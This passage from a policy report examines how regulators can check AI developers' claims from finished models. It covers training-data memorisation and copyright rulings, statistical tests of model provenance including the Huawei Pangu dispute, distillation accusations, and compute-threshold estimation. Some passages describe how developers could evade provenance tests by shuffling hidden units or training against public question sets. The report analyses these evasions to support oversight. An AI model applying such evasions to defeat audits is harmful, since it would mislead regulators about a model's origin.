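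The order in which a tokenizer joined pairs of text fragments also gives clues about the mix of data it was trained on. A tokenizer trained mostly on French will join common French letter pairs earlier than one trained mostly on English. This could help a regulator check a developer's claims about which languages and how much computer code it used. But the evidence concerns the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. OpenAI used GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3, and any developer that borrows a published tokenizer gets its oddities too.

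### Reconstructing data from the weights

Someone with the weights can also try to reconstruct the training data from them without prompting the model. Researchers have recovered recognisable pictures from small image classifiers trained on a few hundred examples, by searching for images that would have produced those weights in training. A language model learns from far more text than its weights could store, so most of that text cannot be recovered.

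Identifying training data is easier if the developer publishes weights from before and after a short stage of training. An investigator can then search a large public collection for documents whose gradients would have moved the weights in a similar direction. Different data can produce the same change in the weights, so a match could suggest which records to ask for but would not prove that the developer used a particular document.

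### Memorisation in court

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT reproduced in reply to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely ruled in GEMA's favour. It compared the replies with the lyrics, which it found too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both the replies and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies. It also held that the exception for data mining did not cover lyrics that remained in the model. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

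The Munich court treated memorisation both as evidence of what the model had learned from and as an infringement in itself. In London, Getty lost its import claim because it had accepted that Stable Diffusion did not contain its photographs. The Munich reasoning could help authors challenge a model trained abroad, either over the copy it contains or over the text it gives to local users. It would not help a songwriter if the model had learned from their lyrics but not retained them.

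American courts have seen less of this evidence. Ahmed and colleagues note that in the two cases decided by the time they wrote, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judges held that training can be fair use and observed that the authors had not shown substantial copying in the models' outputs. Extraction might not have helped Kadrey, at least on *Sandman Slim*, but it could matter more for writers whose books are heavily memorised. American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which might include a model. However, the differences between books make it harder for one author to represent the others in a class action.

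The law also has to deal with copies that appear only sometimes or with small changes. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that a model may reproduce a work almost word for word even when nobody can extract it exactly. Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token passage from a book could count as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B even if the model had only a 10^-21 chance of producing it, because the model gave comparable passages from outside the training data even lower probabilities. Such a passage is good evidence for a regulator checking what the developer trained on, though it may matter little to a claim about outputs because no user will ever see it.

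Litigants may be tempted to claim more than the research supports. Cooper published the criticism of the 85–90% figure after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the figure in copyright cases.

### Works that escape detection

Marks only help with text published after they were added. An author whose novel has been on pirate sites since 2015 cannot mark those copies now, and must rely on the model having memorised enough of the text to reproduce it. Memorisation is most likely for famous books, which appear many times in training data. If a little-known novel was used only once in training, the model will usually have memorised too little to extract. Similarly, Banaei and colleagues could rarely identify a document that had appeared once in their model's training data.

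Memorised passages and ordinary marks don't show whether the developer had permission to use the text. But a newspaper that licenses its archive could put one set of codes on its public website and another in the files it sells. If a website code ranked first, that would show the text came from the public pages, though perhaps through another site that had copied them.

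## Can a regulator tell whether one model was built from another?

Developers often build on an existing model instead of starting from random weights. They may download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. They may also prune it, removing some of its parts to make it smaller, or merge it with other models by averaging their weights. These methods cost far less than pre-training a new model.

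If a developer hides the original model and says that it trained its own from scratch, a regulator in an importing country may ask the wrong company for documents. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the company's duties cover only the modification. A summary of its training data would leave out the trillions of tokens that the original was trained on. Licence terms can also depend on a model's origin. Meta, for example, requires products that use Llama 3 to display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3".

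If the regulator has the weights of both models, a provenance test can show almost beyond doubt that they share an origin. Tests that only query the suspect model are less reliable. The suspect model contains the least evidence when its developer trained it on another model's answers without copying that model's weights.

### Comparing the weights

The simplest test is to subtract one model's weights from the other's. After light fine-tuning, nearly all the differences will be tiny. But heavier training moves the weights further, and nobody can say in advance how small the differences must be to rule out coincidence. Comparing the models' predictions doesn't solve the problem. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found that Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further, predicted text less like Llama 2 than two independently trained models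 did.

Some tests for whether one model was built from another compare the order of the models' hidden units. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of these units, which each do a small calculation, and the layer combines the results. The order doesn't affect the output, so a developer could swap unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, without changing the model's behavior. The random starting weights determine which unit ends up doing what, and further training mostly leaves each unit in its place, so a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's order. If two developers started from different random weights, there is no reason to expect unit 5 in one model to resemble unit 5 in the other.

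The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is:

H₀: θ₁ and θ₂ are statistically independent

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two models. Zhu and colleagues treat only the starting weights as random, so two models with separately drawn starting weights count as independent even if they were trained on the same data.

To test this, the regulator shuffles the hidden units of the first model many times and measures how similar each shuffled copy is to the second model, position by position:

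p-value = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) ÷ (number of shuffles + 1)

This works like the canary lottery, with the model's real order of units in place of the published code. With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. A faster version gets much smaller values without any shuffling. It pairs each unit in the first model with a unit in the second, choosing the pairs that are most alike overall, and checks whether partners sit in the same positions. If unit i has its partner at position π(i), and the layer has h units, the test statistic is:

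r = 1 − 6 × Σ(π(i) − i)² ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

Suppose a layer has five units. If the partners of units 1 to 5 are at positions 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, r is 0.9, which suggests a shared origin. If they are at 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3, r is −0.1. Real layers are so large that even a small positive r is statistically significant. With 10,000 units, chance would produce an r of 0.05 or more only about three times in ten million. The test then combines the p-values from all the layers.

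These p-values are exact if the first model's developer used a training method that treats all hidden units alike, as the usual methods do. They remain exact however the second developer trained its model, so a regulator can rely on a positive result without having to trust the company under investigation.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, the faster version gave p-values below 10^-307, the smallest the computer could represent. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, 37.5% of the amount used for Llama 2 itself. If a single company had done all that extra training, it would probably have passed the Commission's one-third threshold, so the tests can still trace a model after enough further training to give it a new legal provider. The tests also confirmed that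 Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, shared its origin with Llama 2.

A developer can defeat the exact tests in moments by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't affect the model's performance. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test for this case. In many language models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers that it computes from separate sets of weights. The test pairs up the units of the two models twice, once using each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling the units changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree.

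This test's p-values are not proven to be valid, but on the 141 unrelated pairs they were distributed as chance would predict. The test also works on models of different sizes. Meta said it pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make two smaller models, and the test identified which layers of the original each one had kept. When the researchers replaced single layers of a fine-tuned model with new ones trained from scratch to imitate them, the test still detected the connection. It can also detect individual components that two models share, which matters when a developer has spliced several models together. A cleverer disguise might still defeat the test, because nobody can list every way of rewriting a model's weights without changing its behaviour.

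A regulator can't tell from a positive result which model came first. Two companies that separately fine-tuned Llama 2 would produce related models without either copying the other.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, which it said it had developed itself. Four days later a group called HonestAGI accused the company of building the model from Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen-2.5 14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), alleged that Huawei had used "upcycling", which means copying the layers of an ordinary model into a larger one that uses only some of its parts for each token.

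The paper's fingerprint comes from the attention layers, the parts of a model that relate the words in a text to one another. Each layer has four main tables of weights, and the method calculates the standard deviation of each table, which measures how spread out its weights are. This gives four sequences, each with one number per layer, and the method correlates them with the same sequences from the other model. For Pangu and Qwen, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most of the other pairs in a comparison of 12 models fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

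Yoon and colleagues also checked some known derivatives. The fingerprint barely changed when NVIDIA fine-tuned a Llama model and remained similar after Alibaba upcycled one of its own models. Other evidence came from Huawei's published code, which contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the news site TMTPost.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. The lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. The Decoder reported that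 the HonestAGI analysis had since disappeared from GitHub.

The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but a developer can run borrowed code on weights that it trained from scratch. The accusation therefore depends on the fingerprint, which is weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.927 might seem. The fingerprint reduces millions of weights to one number per table, so each correlation is calculated from only a few dozen points. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, and two smooth sequences can correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. A child's height and the price of bread, recorded every year for a decade, would correlate strongly because both rise.

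In the paper's own comparisons, correlations among Alibaba's Qwen models ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to natural variation among models made with similar methods. If similar methods can produce a correlation of 0.9 without copied weights, 0.927 is not far above the normal range. Twelve models are also too few to show how often unrelated pairs score that high.

The allegation that Huawei built its model from Qwen is plausible but unproven. Matching individual units or weights between the two models would be a much better test, and anyone could attempt it because both companies have published their models. Huawei could also release an early checkpoint, which should not resemble Qwen if the company started from random weights.

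### Tests that only query the suspect model

A regulator can't compare weights if the suspect model is available only as an online service. It can still look for traces of the original in the model's answers. Three recent methods do this in different ways:

| Method | Needed from the original model | Needed from the suspect | Queries | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training order | Part of its training data, in order | Token probabilities, or text with some loss of accuracy | 100,000 passages or more | p-value of about 10^-8 or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models |
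| Stemma | Token probabilities | Text | 160 | Caught 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate |
| Provenance sets | Answers from every candidate original | Text | Prompts from a pool of 100,000 | Found both ancestors among 50 candidates 96% of the time |

**Training order.** A language model tends to assign slightly higher probabilities to passages from late in its training, because newer examples partly overwrite older ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* names this effect after the palimpsest, a parchment scraped clean and reused that still shows faint traces of earlier writing. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, which makes the order random. If a second model also assigns higher probabilities to the later passages, it must have some connection to that training run.

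The test statistic is a rank correlation:

ρ = correlation of [log-probability under the suspect − log-probability under a reference model] with [position in the original's training order]

If the suspect model is independent, ρ should be close to zero, whatever data its developer used. For related models ρ is also small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. The test also works better with a reference model that closely resembles the original. In one comparison using 20 million tokens, the p-value was 8 × 10^-20 when the reference was a sibling of the original and 0.008 when it was a model from a different family. Without a reference model, the p-value was 0.21, which is too high to count as evidence that the models are related.

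The test has already revealed, by accident, one false statement about how a model was trained. The research group EleutherAI published a model called pythia-2.8b-deduped, which according to its documentation was trained on a dataset from which duplicates had been removed. The model's probabilities did not correlate with the order of the data in that version, but they did correlate with the order in the version that still had duplicates (p-value about 10^-60). EleutherAI had almost certainly mislabeled the model.

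Further training weakens the signal without erasing it. The test still gave a p-value below 10^-4 for one OLMo model after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, although by then it needed 256 million tokens of queries. Several of the fine-tuned models were averages of others, so the test can work after at least some merging. The experiments didn't cover pruning. The test largely failed to detect three small models, but these had become much worse than their originals at predicting text. A developer who wanted to evade the test might have to accept a similar loss of performance.

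The method also works on services that return only text, though less well. The tester asks the model to continue each passage and records whether the next token is correct. One attempt at each of three million passages gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10^-4 for an OLMo model. At May 2025 prices, running 64 million tokens of passages through one of OpenAI's cheaper models would have cost about $180.

A regulator would need the original developer's help, because few developers publish the order of their training data. That developer may well be the accuser, and it could disclose just part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles. But a dishonest accuser could sort passages by how well the suspect model predicts them and present the result as its training order. The regulator should insist on an order that the accuser can prove it recorded before the suspect model existed.

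Teachers sometimes catch cheats because two pupils have made the same odd mistakes. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies this idea to language models. From 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions, the method selects 40 that the original model answers wrongly in an unusual way. It looks for wrong answers that the model chooses by a wide margin, keeps choosing when the options are reordered, and shares with an unrelated model as rarely as possible. The tester then puts each question to the suspect model four times, with the options in different positions, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the original model's.

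The 87.8% detection rate comes from 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. The related models included fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions of the originals. In a separate experiment, changes to how a service presents a model, such as hidden instructions or access to a search tool, only slightly weakened detection, and the test identified 93.5% of related pairs.

The 1% false-positive rate is imprecise because it rests on only about seven false positives in 672 pairs. It is also too high for a broad search. If a regulator compared a new model with 500 possible originals, one of which was the real one, it should expect about five false alarms. Even if the test also flagged the real original, only about one flag in six would be correct.

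Zhang, Safronov and Martin assumed that the suspect model's developer would not try to evade the test. Evasion might be easy, since the questions come from a public collection and a developer could train its model to answer them differently. A private set of questions would make this harder. The researchers advise against basing enforcement on a Stemma score alone.

Published accuracy figures for such tests may not hold up under other conditions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, built prompts that make the original model slightly more likely to output one randomly chosen token than another, then checked whether the suspect model had the same bias. They reported high detection rates and almost no false positives on about 700 derived models. In the Stemma benchmark, the same method had an AUC of 0.516, barely better than guessing, partly because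 the benchmark often queried the original model with plain text and the suspect in chat format, as a real investigator might have to. When both models received plain text, another competing test had a higher AUC than Stemma's own test, although Stemma's detected more related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate.

**Provenance sets.** A merged model can have several parents, and a fine-tuned model may come from another fine-tuned model. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, therefore return a list of likely ancestors. Their method measures how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's and asks whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. If so, it moves that candidate to the list and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when none stands out. As the number of prompts grows, the method guarantees:

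probability that the list contains every true ancestor in the pool ≥ 1 − α

With α at 0.05 and two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the lists contained 2.1 models on average, so they included few non-ancestors. The benchmark models had at most three billion weights.

This guarantee only limits the error of missing true ancestors, so a list that named all 50 candidates would satisfy it. A regulator that wants to penalise someone needs a limit on the opposite error, which is naming unrelated models. Qiu and colleagues also prove that the list will usually contain no unrelated models, but only if every true ancestor is closer to the suspect than every unrelated candidate by a clear margin.

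Two models can look related even if neither was built from the other. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* describes two Pythia models that EleutherAI trained separately, one on a dataset and the other on a deduplicated copy. On a measure of how often two models predict the same next token, they scored 0.80, while one of them scored only 0.77 against a fine-tuned version of itself. An earlier test based on this measure would have wrongly declared the two models related, with a p-value of about 10^-5. One version of the provenance-set method uses the same kind of measure, so it could make the same mistake. The training-order test avoids this because separately trained models can learn from the same data in different random orders.

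### Distillation

A developer can also copy a model without using its weights, by training a new model (the student) on the answers of the original (the teacher). This is called distillation. The student can start from its own random weights, so the tests of Zhu and colleagues would correctly classify it as independent of the teacher. Its developer could then cite the result to support a "trained from scratch" claim.

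In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee earlier that month.

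Anthropic's evidence came from its own servers, not from tests of the accused companies' models. It linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, details of the requests and patterns such as coordinated activity between accounts. Such logs can be good evidence of who asked the questions, but they don't show what anyone did with the answers. A company might use the answers to compare Claude with its own model and never train on them. A foreign regulator would also have to rely on records selected by Anthropic, a competitor of the accused companies.

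Even if the companies trained on every answer, the traces might be hard to find. If the exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they would come to 16 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of the text in Olmo 3's main pre-training run. But they would make up a much larger share of a post-training dataset, where they could strongly affect how a model reasons and writes.

A model can resemble another without having been deliberately distilled from it, because the web now contains a great deal of text written by AI. This makes resemblance, the most obvious sign of distillation, hard to interpret. Soon after DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users noticed that it often identified itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek might have trained V3 on ChatGPT's answers, or the model might have learned from web pages where people had posted them. DeepSeek gave the second explanation in material published with a paper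 in *Nature* in September 2025. It said that it had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and denied deliberately adding such answers during the last phase of pre-training.

A similarity test can go badly wrong when two models share training data, as the Pythia example shows, and web text generated by the supposed teacher creates the same problem. Stemma's benchmark includes distilled models among the related ones, but its main results combine them with fine-tuned, merged and compressed models. Its 87.8% detection rate therefore can't be applied to distillation alone, especially not when the student shares no weights with its teacher.

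A teacher's developer could collect better evidence by preparing in advance. It could watermark the teacher's answers in a way that carries over to models trained on them. It could also adapt the canary lottery. When an account looks suspicious, the service would generate two answers to each question, send one at random, and later check which one the suspect model assigns a higher probability. If the model consistently favored the answers that were sent, general web data would not explain it, unless the account holder had posted those answers online.

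Server logs don't help when the teacher is open-weight, because the student's developer can run it privately. The regulator would then need to see the student's training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* describes a test of whether a given model wrote a piece of text, which compares that model with copies that were given the last part of their training data in a different order. For an OLMo 2 model with seven billion weights, 640 tokens of text gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06. A training set would supply far more text. If the teacher is a closed service and its developer has kept the teacher's answers, the regulator could search the student's training data for them.

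## Can training compute be worked out from the finished model?

A regulator can only partly work out training compute from the finished model. Training compute depends mainly on how many weights a model has and how many tokens it was trained on. Anyone can count the weights of an open-weight model, but not the tokens, because training on ten times as much text doesn't change the model's size. For a closed model, a regulator usually can't count either. Outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of three, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

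### The thresholds

Legislators chose compute because developers can estimate it before training ends, and because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use it only as a first filter, to identify models that might be dangerous. Tests of those models would then help determine what safeguards they need.

| Source | Threshold | Consequence |
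|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | The model normally counts as general-purpose |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk |
| European Commission guidelines | More than a third of the original model's training compute | A company that modifies a model becomes a provider |
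| California's Senate Bill 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The developer owes duties for "frontier" models |

California's heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the state counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's training compute. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Two federal rules that used a threshold of 10^26 operations are no longer in force. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI in January 2025, and the Commerce Department abandoned an export rule called the AI Diffusion Framework that May.

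Regulators will have to apply these thresholds to many more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028.

Companies that modify someone else's model face the same problem as regulators, because they may not know how much compute the original took. A company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of that compute. If it can't estimate the original figure, the law firm Freshfields explains, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. Suppose a company uses 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune a model without systemic risk that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The threshold is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company is well below it. If the company couldn't estimate the original figure,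 the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the same fine-tuning would make it a provider.

### Six operations per weight per token

The usual estimate of training compute is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens used in training, counting repeats. When the model reads a token, it multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight.

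The training software then works backwards through the model. For each weight, it calculates the gradient and how the error depends on the incoming number, which it needs to adjust earlier layers. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass uses four operations per weight, bringing the total to six.

The formula leaves out the work of relating the words in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. In a standard design, this work increases the total by a fraction of roughly L ÷ (12w), where L is the number of tokens the model reads at once and w is the number of values it uses to represent each token. If w is 5,000, reading 6,000 tokens at once adds about 10%, and reading 60,000 doubles the total.

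The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for estimating compute accept the formula for models with many more weights than a twelfth of L, a condition that every large language model easily meets. The 2020 paper that the guidelines cite sets a much stricter condition, comparing L with w instead. A provider that trains mainly on very long documents could therefore follow the guidelines and still report too little compute.

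Many recent models are "mixtures of experts". Their layers contain many sets of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models, N should include only the active weights, which are those that process a given token. Anyone who downloads the model can work out this number, because the files include the number of experts each token uses.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Its developer reported pre-training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active weights gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. Mistakenly counting all the weights would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

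### An example with both figures published

Olmo 3 is a convenient test because the Allen Institute published both figures, 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens for the main pre-training run:

C ≈ 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

If the institute had published only the weights, a regulator would have had to guess the number of tokens:

| Tokens assumed | Estimated compute | Position |
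|---|---|---|
| 0.55 trillion | 1.1 × 10^23 | Barely above the general-purpose criterion |
| 5.5 trillion (actual) | 1.1 × 10^24 | About a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold |
| 55 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above the systemic-risk threshold |

Knowing a model's size doesn't help much in estimating how many tokens it was trained on. The Commission's guidelines include calculations for several unnamed models, including one with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (about 870 per weight) and one with 600 million weights trained on 36 trillion tokens (60,000 per weight). The smaller model took more compute to train, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP compared with 7.5 × 10^22 for the larger one. Olmo 3, by comparison, was trained on about 170 tokens per weight.

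The other way to estimate compute starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is always well below 100%, partly because chips wait for data and for one another. Olmo 3's main run used 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for about 44 days, or 3.9 billion chip-seconds, and each chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, which the Commission assumes in its own examples, the estimate is 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the estimate from weights and tokens. The two estimates agree if utilisation averaged 27%, which is low but believable if the 44 days include interruptions.

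A regulator who trusted the chip records could confirm that Olmo 3 fell below the compute threshold without knowing the chips' utilisation or the number of training tokens. Even if all 1,024 chips had run at peak speed for the full 56 days of training, they would have done only 4.9 × 10^24 operations, about half the threshold.

The hardware method can also give misleading estimates. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training, on chips with the same peak speed as the H100. It did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Assuming the chips ran at 50% of their 8-bit peak gives 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost three times the estimate from weights and tokens and just below the EU threshold.

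A regulator cannot read any of the hardware figures from the weights, so it needs the developer's records. Monitoring devices in data centres might one day provide the figures independently, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists unsolved technical problems.

### What providers have to count

The Commission lets providers use either method. It calls them the hardware-based and architecture-based approaches, and the second includes the formula with six operations. Providers must count every operation equally, whatever number format they use. For the systemic-risk threshold, they should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

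| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (text written by a model for use in training), including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training several versions whose weights the developer later merges | Yes |
| Failed experiments from which only the staff learned something | No |
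| Training the original model used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |

Both of the parallel runs that the Allen Institute merged for Olmo 3 would therefore count, but a regulator who saw only the merged weights would not know there had been two.

Reinforcement learning leaves a bigger gap in the estimate. The model generates many attempts at each problem, which takes about two operations per active weight per token, not counting the compute for weight updates. The finished model contains no record of how many attempts were made, and an estimate based on pre-training tokens leaves them out.

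This mattered less when the EU drafted the AI Act, because pre-training then accounted for 90–99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI development, argues that developers now rely heavily on synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning, and that laws often leave out the compute these use. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by counting the compute used for private synthetic data and for everything that directly updates the weights.

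The official counting rules leave a large gap for distillation. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^26 FLOP training a teacher model with 400 billion active weights, then uses it to generate a trillion tokens of private text. A student with 30 billion weights is trained on that text and nine trillion other tokens. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the text takes 0.8 × 10^24, so the student's official total is 2.6 × 10^24. That is well below the EU threshold of 10^25, even though the student depended on a teacher trained with 20 times the threshold.

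Providers may use any estimate they believe is accurate to within 30%, and they must document their assumptions. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 and be within the permitted error. Any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 leaves some doubt about which side of the threshold the model is on.

### Estimates of closed models

Outsiders' estimates have much larger errors. For its database of AI models, Epoch uses the same two methods when developers have published enough information. Otherwise, it sometimes compares a model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch labels an estimate "confident" if it should be within a factor of about three of the truth, "likely" if within a factor of ten, and "speculative" if within a factor of about 30. Even with a "confident" estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure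 could be 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold.

When the Commission published its guidelines in 2025, Epoch had identified at least 201 models above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. So Epoch could not confidently classify nearly two in five of these models.

Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 provided a rare check on such estimates. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. In the discussion that backslashN started on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov explained how the news had changed an earlier guess about the Claude Opus 4 models. Nesov had used Anthropic's prices, with assumptions about its profit margin and the utilisation of its chips, to estimate the number of active weights. The next step was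 to assume a number of tokens per weight that would make good use of the compute:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation when serving customers | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Active weights | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active weight | 120 | 60 |
| Training compute, from the formula | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The revised estimate is about a quarter of the earlier one, although no single assumption changed by more than a factor of two. An error in the number of weights affects the estimate twice, because the estimated number of tokens also depends on it. The revision is still a guess, since Anthropic did not give figures for individual models.

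Politicians have relied on similar numbers. On 30 November 2026, days before the disclosure, the former Trump administration adviser David Sacks criticised a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOPs as about 100 times too low for leading models, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His comparison implies that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOPs. Some unusually large models may have used that much, but most of Anthropic's models that year used at most a tenth of it.

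### Does capability reveal compute?

A regulator can measure what a model can do even if its developer discloses nothing. But the regulator can't work out how much compute was used in training from test scores alone, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one scale, so that models that never took the same tests can be compared. It estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. A regulator who estimated a new model's training compute by comparing it with last year's models could therefore easily place it on the wrong side of the EU threshold.

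Sixfold is also only an average, and a developer with better methods than its competitors can be well ahead of it. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares two older models, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They were trained with roughly the same compute, but Qwen2 could complete much longer tasks.

The relationship between capability and training compute also changes over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to models that reason at length before answering. A formula fitted to earlier models would probably overestimate the pre-training compute of later ones.

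Even the capability score depends on how the regulator runs the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute during the test. The same model may therefore look weak when it is allowed little compute during the test and strong when it is allowed more, although its training compute is the same.

Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, might seem a better guide. Kaplan notes that the loss measured after pre-training does not depend on reinforcement learning. It falls as developers add weights and tokens, so a regulator who knew the loss and the number of weights could in principle solve for the tokens. DeepMind researchers fitted a widely used formula for this in 2022:

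loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

For a model with 32 billion weights, the predicted loss is 1.91 with 5.5 trillion tokens and 1.86 with 55 trillion. Ten times as much text lowers the loss by less than 3%. Training on different text can easily change the loss by more than that, and the formula's constants depend on the developer's data and methods. The regulator would also need the model from before post-training, which many developers do not release.

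Compute is only weakly linked to capability, which is a problem for the thresholds themselves. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, since smaller clusters might be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov was less pessimistic. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and newer methods have cut the requirement by a factor of three, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. That is far more than most developers can afford, though the requirement will keep falling.

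California has to reconsider its threshold soon. Recommendations on the definition of a frontier model are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes baseline standards for all AI companies, which would not depend on compute.

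The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models. It can therefore base a decision on tests of the finished model when it cannot check the developer's compute figure.

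## Can a regulator tell whether a model was tested and overseen as claimed?

A regulator in an importing country can test a foreign model and learn a good deal about whether it is safe enough to use now. But the regulator can't tell much from the results about whether the developer did the testing and oversight that it claims, or that laws such as the EU AI Act require. Testing leaves no trace in the weights, and the evidence of oversight, such as monitoring how a model behaves during training, is mostly in the developer's own files.

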